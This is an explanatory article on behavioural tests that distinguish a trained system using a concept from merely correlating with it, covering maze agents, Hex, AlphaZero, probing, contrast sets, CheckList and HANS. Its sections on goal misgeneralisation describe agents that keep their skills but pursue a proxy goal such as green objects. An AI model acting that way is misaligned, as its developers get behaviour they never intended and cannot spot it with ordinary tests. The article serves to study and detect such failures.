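# Behavioural Tests for Whether a Trained Agent Uses a Concept or Only Correlates with It

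## What is the difference between using a concept and correlating with it?

A machine-learning system can give right answers for a reason that has little to do with the question. Behavioural tests for concept use are designed to detect this by creating a situation where the right reason and a shortcut lead to different answers, then checking which answer the system gives. Researchers first developed these tests for language models and later applied them to agents that play board games and video games.

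Suppose a developer trains an agent to find its way out of mazes, rewarding it when it reaches the exit door. The layout and the position of the exit vary from maze to maze, but the exit door is always green and nothing else is. After enough training, the agent gets out nearly every time.

The agent may have learned the rule "go to the exit" or the rule "go to the green thing". Every exit in these mazes is green, so both rules lead to the same square, produce the same moves and earn the same reward. If the developer tests the agent on a thousand fresh mazes that also have green exits, it will do well on those too. The developer therefore can't tell from scores on such mazes which rule the agent follows.

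Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal (the exit) with a proxy goal (the green thing), and call a maze "non-distinguishing" if all behaviour that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a maze never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy. In a "distinguishing" maze, such as one with a red exit and a green box in the opposite corner, some behaviour is optimal for the proxy but falls well short on the true goal.

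A few distinguishing mazes in the training set may not be enough. If they make up one maze in a thousand, and the maximum score in any maze is 1, an agent that always heads for green loses at most a thousandth of a point on average. Real training stops near the best possible score, so it could well stop with such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that this outcome is possible; how likely it is depends on which rules the learner tends to adopt. It does happen, though. In the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner after the researchers moved the cheese.

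### Concept, cue and shortcut

In these tests, a concept is a feature or pattern of a situation that has definite implications for the right answer or action wherever it occurs. The exit of a maze is a concept, since reaching it ends the maze whatever colour the exit is. A cue is a feature that accompanied the concept in training but does not determine what the agent should do, such as the exit's green colour. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a cue, so it works on the training data but fails when the cue and the concept no longer occur together.

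The literature has several names for a cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats "spurious feature" and "shortcut feature" as near synonyms, though "spurious" tends to suggest an accident in a badly built dataset, and "shortcut" a feature that a model easily comes to rely on.

Using a concept is harder to define, and the most practical definition comes from a study of the board game Hex. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined a program that plays Hex, in which two players take turns filling six-sided cells and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite edges of the board. The simplest pattern that Hex players learn to spot is the bridge, which is two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them, either of which would join the pair. If the opponent takes one of these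 cells, the player can take the other and complete the connection. A bridge therefore implies a connection anywhere on the board and at any stage of the game.

Lovering and colleagues count an agent as understanding a concept if it recognises the concept and exploits its implications in play. To use a concept, an agent must also do this where the usual cues are absent, a condition the maze makes necessary.

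This standard is deliberately modest. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the nature of concepts is debated, and their definition does not try to settle the debate. An agent uses the concept of a bridge if it answers the opponent's intrusion correctly on every sort of board, even if it has no words for a bridge. Reciting the definition is not enough if the agent then lets the opponent cut the bridge. Correlation is a much weaker requirement. A system's answers correlate with a concept if they tend to be right when the concept is present, and in the green-door mazes an agent that follows colour meets this requirement as well as one that follows exits.

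The standard way of testing a machine-learning system cannot distinguish using a concept from correlating with it. Researchers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts contain the same regularities. They call such a test set "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on i.i.d. tests but fail on out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ systematically from the training data.

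In a simple demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its performance fell to chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fitted the original pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no i.i.d. test could have distinguished them.

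An out-of-distribution test helps only if it changes the feature that the suspected shortcut relies on. Randomising the size of the stars and moons would expose a network that counted pixels, but not one that used the location rule. Mazes twice as large as any in training would also be out of distribution, but if their exits were still green, the developer would learn about the agent's navigation and not whether it seeks exits or green things.

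The data also don't determine which rule counts as the concept. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution depends on who is judging. If the developer had wanted an agent that collects green objects, "go to the exit" would be the shortcut. What the designer wants from the system therefore determines which rule is the concept and which is the cue, and any test relies on that choice.

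The problem is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story, based on a personal communication from the early 1990s, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtly different colours on its walls. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

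### How the systems learn

A language model learns in at least two stages. In pre-training, it processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to get better at predicting missing or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second. These small datasets often contain unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues cite the case of BERT, a widely used language model, on a dataset of arguments where the presence of the word "not" was enough to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance. Fine-tuning is part of what developers now call post-training, and improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from that stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

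Reinforcement learning has no labelled answers. An agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that may be zero for most steps. It learns a policy, a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The reward for walking through a green exit is a single number, with no separate parts for the exit and the colour. So while the two coincide, reward alone cannot steer the agent towards seeking exits rather than seeking green, or the reverse.

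In a two-player game the agent also needs an opponent, and in self-play it chooses the moves for both sides. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as modelling the opponent with the agent's own policy, with the roles reversed. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained to superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from only the rules (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Self-play removes the habits of human players from the training data, but the agent still sees only the positions that its own play leads to. A feature that happens to accompany a concept in those positions can mislead it, as the green paint misleads the agent in the maze.

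AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each move, and a value, which is a forecast of the result. A program could simply play the most probable move. AlphaZero first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which tries out continuations of the game before committing to a move. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, breaks the basic version of MCTS into four steps, which the program repeats thousands of times:

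1. Select: starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree of positions examined so far.
2. Expand: add a new position to the tree.
3. Play out: continue from there to the end of the game, in the original version with random moves.
4. Backpropagate: carry the result back up the path and update the counts of wins and visits along it.

The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the search has hardly tried. A common rule scores each move as w/n + C√(ln N / n), where w is the number of wins after that move, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. In Plaat's example, a position has had two visits, one to each of two moves, and C is 1. The move that led to a win scores 1 + 0.83 = 1.83 and the move that led to a loss scores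 0.83, so the search picks the winning move again. As the search repeats that move, its second term shrinks and the other move's second term grows, until the search tries the other move again.

AlphaZero lets its network guide this process. The search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it judges the positions it reaches by the network's value. It then produces its own set of move probabilities, usually better than those the network started with, and these become the network's training target. Silver and colleagues train the network to minimise

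(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v the network's forecast, π the search's move probabilities and p the network's. The first term punishes bad forecasts, the second pulls the network's moves towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters θ small.

Search complicates testing such an agent. MCTS may find the right reply to an attack on a bridge by trying it and reaching a win, even if the network alone would have missed it. Tests of the whole program and of the network alone can therefore give different results for the same concept.

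Probing examines a network from the inside, using its activations, the numbers each layer produces while processing an input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method. The researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, records the activations at some layer, and trains a separate, usually simple classifier to predict a property of the input from them. For Hex, the property might be whether the board contains a bridge. A high score means that the activations contain information about the property. The property's extractability is how easily a classifier can learn to predict it from the activations.

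A probe's raw score can overstate what the network encodes, because the probe does some learning of its own. One remedy that Belinkov discusses is a control task, in which the researcher scrambles the labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. The researcher then counts only the margin by which the probe scores higher on the real task than on the scrambled one.

### Encoded, used, pursued

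Three different claims about an agent are easy to confuse: that its network encodes the concept, that the agent uses the concept, and that the agent's goal depends on it.

A probe can show that a network encodes a concept, but not whether the network uses it. The maze agent's activations might record exactly where the exit is while its movements depend on colour alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a network can carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never use. Belinkov reports that he, Ravichander and Hovy built datasets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. They found that a probe could still learn to read the property from a model trained on these datasets.

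Behavioural tests most directly address whether an agent uses a concept. Lovering and colleagues ran both probing experiments and behavioural tests on their Hex agent because information "may be encoded but not used". They regard passing a behavioural test as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the agent has the concept.

An agent can use a concept skilfully and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the developer locks the exit door and leaves the key somewhere in the maze, and the agent learns to fetch the key first. The developer then paints the exit red and adds a green cupboard that the same key opens. The agent finds the key somewhere no key has been before, carries it across the maze and unlocks the cupboard instead of the exit. It has used the concept of a key correctly, but for the wrong goal.

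This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues see it as related to shortcut learning, with the shortcut lying in the reward function that the agent behaves as if it were maximising. The "as if" is needed because the evidence is a pattern of behaviour, which may not correspond to any single thing inside the network. A test of goals must also leave the agent able to reach either target, because if it gets lost, the developer can't tell which one it was pursuing.

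## How is a situation designed so that only the concept gives the right answer?

A maze with a red exit and a green box in the opposite corner tests whether an agent goes to the exit or to green things. But an agent can fail the maze for reasons unrelated to colour, such as getting lost, or pass by luck if the exit is on its way to the box. Most of the work in designing a behavioural test is ruling out these other explanations.

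### The concept and its rivals

The designer first writes the concept as a rule that gives an answer in every situation the test could contain. "Go to the exit" is such a rule if each maze has exactly one exit.

The designer then uses the training data to list the cues that could have stood in for the concept. Colour is the obvious candidate in the mazes, but every exit may also have been on an outer wall, or far from the start. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes such regularities in DROP, a dataset of questions about the numbers and events in a paragraph. The most frequent answer to "How many...?" was 2, and questions about the order of events typically followed the order of the text.

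A trained system may ignore a cue even if the cue predicts the label in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for such cues in MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. When the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high as otherwise. Yet neither of the two language models they trained on MNLI relied on this pattern.

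### Four kinds of situation

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models, sorts items into four kinds, according to whether they contain only the concept, only the cue, both or neither.

The developer can do the same sorting for the maze by placing a single object in it and watching whether the agent goes there. The table shows what the agent would do under each of four possible rules.

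| Object | Kind | "Go to exits" | "Go to green things" | "Go to green exits" | "Go to exits and to green things" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green exit | Both | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Red exit | Concept only | Goes | Stays away | Stays away | Goes |
| Green box | Cue only | Stays away | Goes | Stays away | Goes |
| Red box | Neither | Stays away | Stays away | Stays away | Stays away |

Red exits and green boxes are diagnostic cases, because the concept and the cue lead to different answers. Green exits and red boxes are control cases. The developer needs red exits to distinguish an agent that seeks exits from one that seeks only green exits, and green boxes to distinguish it from one that seeks both exits and anything green.

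Language researchers often have to test without concept-only items. Lovering, Jha and colleagues tested models on 1,000 items of each kind when they used artificial sequences of numbers, and scored each kind separately. For English sentences, they found concept-only items hard to generate and tested on the other three kinds. One of their concepts was the correct use of words like "ever", and the cue was the presence of a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both the concept and the cue. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has the cue but is ungrammatical, because "not" is in the wrong part of the sentence to permit "ever". A model that accepted "ever" only when the grammar was right and the sentence contained "no" or "not" would pass all three kinds of item, even though its rule is too narrow.

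### Matched pairs and expected answers

To test which object the agent prefers, the developer can put two objects in each maze and build the mazes in pairs. The diagnostic maze has a red exit and a green box, and its control has the same layout with the colours swapped. If the agent regularly reaches the exit in the controls and the box in the diagnostic mazes, the colours caused the difference.

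Everything else should vary from pair to pair, including the maze's size, layout and starting point. If the exit were always nearer than the box, an agent that went to the nearest object would pass every maze. The colours should vary too, because if the diagnostic exits were always red, the developer could mistake an agent that avoids red for one that seeks green. Language tests face similar problems. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) built its challenge set, HANS, with a vocabulary chosen so that every generated sentence was plausible, since a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" just for being absurd.

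The developer also decides in advance what counts as a pass. For example, the agent might pass only if it reaches the exit before touching the box, by a route at most twice as long as the shortest one. Choosing the criterion after seeing the results makes it too easy to explain away a surprising result. In a maze, a short program can find the shortest route and confirm that the agent can reach both the exit and the box. In some games, the right answer is equally certain in positions where one side has a forced win.

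For language, people usually do the checking. BLiMP is a large English benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. According to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which describes a Romanian counterpart, a majority of human judges agreed with BLiMP's label on 96.4% of the pairs they checked, though individual judges agreed only 88.6% of the time.

Human checks of test items have to cover each type of item separately, because a high average can hide problems with one type. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) had three people judge each of 896 automatically generated items, and the majority chose the intended answer on 96.65% of them. For the conative construction (as in "she kicked at the ball"), the figure was only 67.86%. If a model does badly on those items, the fault may lie with the items.

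### What the scores look like

Suppose the developer builds 100 matched pairs and runs three agents on them. The intervals in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives each agent's score on an ordinary test set made up of 95% control mazes and 5% diagnostic mazes.

| Agent | Control cases passed | Diagnostic cases passed | Ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 of 100 (90–98%) | 91 of 100 (84–95%) | 95.8% |
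| B | 96 of 100 (90–98%) | 8 of 100 (4–15%) | 91.6% |
| C | 55 of 100 (45–64%) | 52 of 100 (42–62%) | 54.9% |

A's ordinary score is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 91 = 95.75, and B's is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 8 = 91.6. On an ordinary test of 100 mazes, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. With several thousand mazes, the developer could be confident that the gap was real, but would probably conclude that B was a slightly worse navigator. On the diagnostic cases the gap is 83 points, and B's score of 8 shows that it nearly always fails when the exit isn't green.

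Agent C shows why the controls are necessary. It does no better when the exit is green than in the diagnostic cases, so its main problem is probably getting through mazes at all, and we can learn little from the test about which object it would prefer if it could reach either. Without the controls, C would seem to fall between A and B, drawn to green about half the time.

The drop from control to diagnostic cases is not enough by itself, either. It is 5 points for A and 3 for C, so C seems less dependent on colour even though it can barely navigate. The developer has to report both rates.

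The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method for rates near 0 or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For B's diagnostic cases, p = 0.08 and n = 100, so the interval is 0.041 to 0.150. The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the developer made the 100 pairs by recolouring and rotating five layouts, the true uncertainty could be much larger. The intervals also apply only to mazes like those in the test, and don't cover a cue the developer never thought of.

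Because the mazes come in pairs, the developer can also count the pairs in which an agent passes both, which gives much less credit for luck. From the totals, A must have passed both in at least 87 pairs, and B in at most 8. If C's passes are more or less random, it would pass both in about 29 (0.55 × 0.52 = 0.286).

### Ways of producing the items

A maze generator can produce as many pairs as the developer wants. Sentence pairs are harder to produce, and researchers have settled on a few methods, each of which misses different cases.

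**Templates** are sentence patterns with slots. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, filled the pattern "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" from word lists to get sentences like "I didn't love the food", which a program that rates sentiment should mark as negative. Google's commercial program got 76.4% of these negation tests wrong. Templates give the designer tight control over the wording, but a thousand sentences from one template still test only one construction, so a model that passes may fail on other forms of negation.

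CheckList, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, uses three types of test. One is the minimum functionality test, a set of simple labelled cases, often made from templates, that checks a single ability. One set contained sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should be classified as positive or neutral. A fine-tuned BERT misclassified 84.8% of these, although it correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in its ordinary validation data. Because these tests are deliberately easy, a failure is informative, but a pass doesn't show that the model can handle harder sentences.

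An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets to airlines, for example "Cuba" with "Canada", the Google program's rating shifted in 20.8% of cases. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer only in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive, but the Google program's rating rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases with negative additions like this. Neither test needs labelled data, so testers can run both on real text, but a program that gives every input the same rating passes both.

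A **minimal pair** is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "the girls are playing" and "the girls is playing". A language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The test needs no fine-tuning or instructions, which removes two possible causes of failure. But a model could pass on this pair without the concept of agreement, by matching the verb to the nearest noun, because "girls" is both the subject and the nearest noun. The pair "The teachers of the girl are playing" and "The teachers of the girl is playing" rules this out, because matching the verb to the nearest noun, "girl", favours the wrong sentence. The scoring can also mislead. *BLiMP-RO* notes that adjusting for sentence length and word frequency can change results.

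**Contrast sets** are made by slightly editing items from an existing test set, usually so that the right answer changes. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built the dataset make the edits. Formally, a contrast set around an item x is a sample of correctly labelled items x′ within some small distance of x. Since nobody has a satisfactory measure of distance between sentences, Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge what counts as a small edit. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every item right, which is the same idea as counting pairs of mazes.

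One of their examples tests a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that uses only the words "demanded talks with" must give the same answer for both sentences, so it gets at most one right. The parser they tested scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but it got every sentence right in 17.3% of 150 such sets.

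An advantage of contrast sets is that the designer doesn't have to identify the cue. A shortcut that relies only on unedited text gives the same answer before and after the edit, so it must get one of the two versions wrong. A shortcut that relies on the edited words can still succeed. For instance, if the experts usually reversed the meaning by inserting "not", a model could pass by reacting to that word.

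Contrast sets and invariance tests complement each other. Both can start from an item that contains the concept and the cue. A contrast set removes the concept, leaving a cue-only item. The answer should change, and a model that doesn't use the concept will fail. An invariance test removes the cue instead, leaving a concept-only item. The answer should stay the same, and a model that depends on the cue will fail.

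Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Model scores fell on all ten, by 4.6 points (for a dataset of claims and arguments) to 25.7 points (for DROP). Harder questions could also have caused such drops, so researchers who had not written the edits took four of the tests. On film reviews, they did about as well on the edited items (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%). On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out whom a text is referring to, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so harder questions may explain some of the model's drop from 70.5% to 55.4%.

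The main drawback of having experts edit the items is the time it takes. Most items took one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per thousand, but the parsing items took 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues advise the experts not to look at a model's answers while they edit, because the items would then become biased towards that model's quirks.

Later work applies CheckList's types of test to new settings. Racharak and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, apply them to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, adapted them to an agent that plays a strategy game by looking ahead with a learned model of the game. The rules of the game determine the expected answers. For example, a base can never regain health, so any predicted future in which it does is wrong.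 Swapping the top and bottom lanes of the map should only swap the predictions.

### Automatic generation and checking

In 2020 Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could write good contrast sets, because making an edit that changes the right answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. Language models have since improved enough for researchers to try this. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) prompts a language model to change a premise as little as possible so that it has a chosen relation to an unchanged hypothesis.

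Ravuru and Srivastava automate more of the process, including the search for cues. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a line of code that is true or false of any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, and check them again on separate data.
3. The system looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the usual one. These are cue-only items, and a model that relies on the pattern will still tend to predict its usual label.
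4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. If the tested model's probability for the usual label then falls, the system counts the pattern as one that the model uses.

This procedure produced ten patterns on MNLI. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training, relied on six. In an audit of 100 rewritten examples, 94 had kept their correct label. A 6% error rate hardly matters for an effect as large as agent B's, but it would matter a great deal in deciding whether a system that scores 91% has any weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't find cues that can't be written as a line of code, such as style or topic, and that a rewrite may change more than the target pattern.

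Using language models to check the items is riskier. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked three language models to validate minimal pairs that people had already judged. On 348 pairs from BLiMP, models that chose between the two sentences agreed with the human majority about 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9 to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Most labels were right, so a checker that nearly always agreed with the label looked accurate while missing most of the wrong ones. These detection rates are imprecise because the BLiMP sample had only 19 bad pairs.

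The models also flagged good pairs, and not at random. Tang and Qu gave the BLiMP pairs and a larger set in Quebec French to ten other language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, these models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main validator had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random had no effect. When Tang and Qu repeated the test in Dutch, with the method fixed beforehand, the gap was 13.4 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the filtering mainly distorted their absolute scores.

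Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models have similar preferences because they learned from similar text, though they did not test this explanation. The ten models were also fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters. If the explanation is right, the similarity is a particular problem for diagnostic cases, because a validator that shares a shortcut with the system under test will flag the items on which the shortcut fails. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them.

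People can also check more than the label. For *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark built on generated pairs of texts that differ in one concept, 13 annotators rated each text for fluency and logical consistency. They also rated how likely the same person would be to have written the second text in a parallel world where only that concept was different.

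## What have challenge sets shown about language models?

Researchers tested language systems with constructed examples long before they worried about shortcuts in neural networks. Early test suites checked whether a system could handle some aspect of meaning or grammar. Later ones, most notably HANS, targeted a particular shortcut with sentences on which it gives the wrong answer.

### Early tests

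FraCaS (Cooper et al., 1996) contains 346 handwritten inference problems, each with one or more sentences and a yes-or-no question. The suite groups the problems by aspect of meaning, such as plurals, comparatives, or quantifiers like "every" and "most", so a system's results show which kinds of inference it can handle. But FraCaS came without training data, so its designers had no particular correlated cues to separate from the concepts.

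Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested subject-verb agreement, where the obvious shortcut is to match the verb to the nearest noun. That shortcut fails on "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Linzen and colleagues call "cabinet" an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

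In one study, an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward, was trained on about 121,500 sentences from Wikipedia. Each sentence stopped just before a verb, and the network had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time. But a network that saw only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time, so most Wikipedia sentences are a poor test of whether a network has mastered agreement.

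When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the network's error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, compared with 0.7% and 1.4% when that noun matched the subject. Matching the verb to the most recent noun would have produced an error in every sentence where that noun was an attractor, so the network had learned something better. Even with four attractors, it was wrong in only 17.6% of cases. But it depended heavily on small grammatical words. When a relative clause contained the attractor, the error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with a word like "that" and 25% if it didn't (as in "The landmarks this article lists here are...").

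Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A large language model from Google, trained on a billion words, chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks could not learn agreement from predicting words alone and needed more direct training on it. But *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes later LSTMs that were trained only to predict the next word and got agreement right with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

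Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, moved from grammar to meaning. She took sentences from experiments on human readers and had BERT fill in the last word, which is close to what BERT does in pre-training. There were three sets:

- **Inference from context.** A man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss, and asks the woman to stop wearing that ___. The right word is "lipstick", and the wrong ones include "mascara".
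- **Role reversal.** "Served" is a good ending for "which customer the waitress had ___" but a poor one for "which waitress the customer had ___".
- **Negation.** "Bird" makes "A robin is a ___" true and "A robin is not a ___" false, while "tree" does the opposite.

The larger of two BERT models gave the good ending a higher probability than the bad ones in 79.4% of the inference items. In 86.4% of the role-reversal items, it gave the ending a higher probability when the roles were in the right order. In the negation test, it gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones. For example, it rated "bird" more probable than "tree" whether or not the sentence contained "not".

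BERT did better on negated sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The larger model favoured the true ending in all of these. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more common in the training text, in which case BERT could complete them without using the concept of negation. All her test sets are small (the simple negation sentences use only 18 subject nouns), but a result of 0% is unlikely to be due to chance.

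Some of BERT's success on the inference items also came from cues. Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, which destroys most of its meaning, and checked whether the expected word was still among the model's top five predictions. For the larger BERT, it was in 39.2% of cases, compared with 52.9% when the words were in order. Many of the items it still got right contained a word that hinted at the answer, such as "touchdown" for "football".

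### HANS

The task in MNLI, called natural language inference, is to label a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), "contradiction" or "neutral". By 2019, models trained on MNLI were good at this, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models were often just checking whether the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise.

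They built HANS to test for this rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent heuristic, it implies any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. The last two columns of the table show how many MNLI training examples support and contradict each heuristic.

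| Heuristic | Where it is right | Where it is wrong | Support | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
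| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts. MNLI has 392,702 training examples, so only about one in 1,500 contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic, the broadest one. That is even rarer than the one maze in a thousand that might not be enough to stop an agent from chasing green things. Of the 261 contradicting examples, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

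For each heuristic that HANS tests, McCoy and colleagues wrote five control templates, on which the heuristic gives the right answer, and five diagnostic templates, on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. No example for one heuristic also fit a narrower one.

HANS uses plausible sentences, and only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly be expected to predict this if its training data contained "believed" only with a simple object, as in "I believed the man".

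McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN is given each sentence's grammatical structure. The fourth, BERT, was then one of the best models for the task. On HANS, "contradiction" and "neutral" both counted as "non-entailment", so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap, diagnostic | Subsequence, diagnostic | Constituent, diagnostic |
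|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models answered "entailment" to almost everything in HANS, as a model that used the heuristics would. Every model scored between 93% and 100% on the control cases for every heuristic, so the low diagnostic scores don't come from a general difficulty with the vocabulary or with short, artificial sentences.

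BERT got 39% of the diagnostic conjunction items right, such as recognising that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not imply "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% of the subject-object swaps right, such as recognising that "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", though these look easier for a person. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT does well on agreement tests, which require it to distinguish subjects from objects at least some of the time. They think BERT probably had the information it needed, but that MNLI provided too little training signal for it to use that information for inference. SPINN's better scores on the constituent items suggest that model design also matters.

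HANS is also harder for people than MNLI is. The 95 crowdworkers who passed the attention checks got 76% of the HANS items right, while an earlier study had found 92% on MNLI for workers from the same platform. Some of the sentences are confusing even to careful readers, although three linguists who didn't know about the project scored 97%. Unlike the models, the crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of item, scoring 75% when the right answer was "entailment" and 77% when it wasn't, so overlap does not seem to have misled them.

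### Adding the missing examples

If the models failed because MNLI had so few contradicting examples, adding some should help. McCoy and colleagues retrained the models with 30,000 added examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI, generated from the same 30 types as HANS. BERT's score rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA still got only 26% of the diagnostic lexical overlap items right, because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from its reverse.

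A perfect score after such training could mean that BERT had learned to use sentence structure, or that it had memorised which label goes with which template. To find out, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models several times, each time leaving out six of the 30 types and then testing the models on those six.

Some of what BERT learned from the added examples generalised. It got 100% of the subject-object swaps right, although the added examples included none, and its score on sentences like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" (which does not imply "The senator saw the actor") rose from 1% to 93%.

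The results for passives were very different. "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", but not "The authors supported the tourists". When the added examples included only passive pairs without the implication, BERT scored 0% on pairs with it, all of which it had previously got right. Adding only pairs with the implication produced a score of 0% on those without it. In both cases BERT seems to have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise goes with one label.

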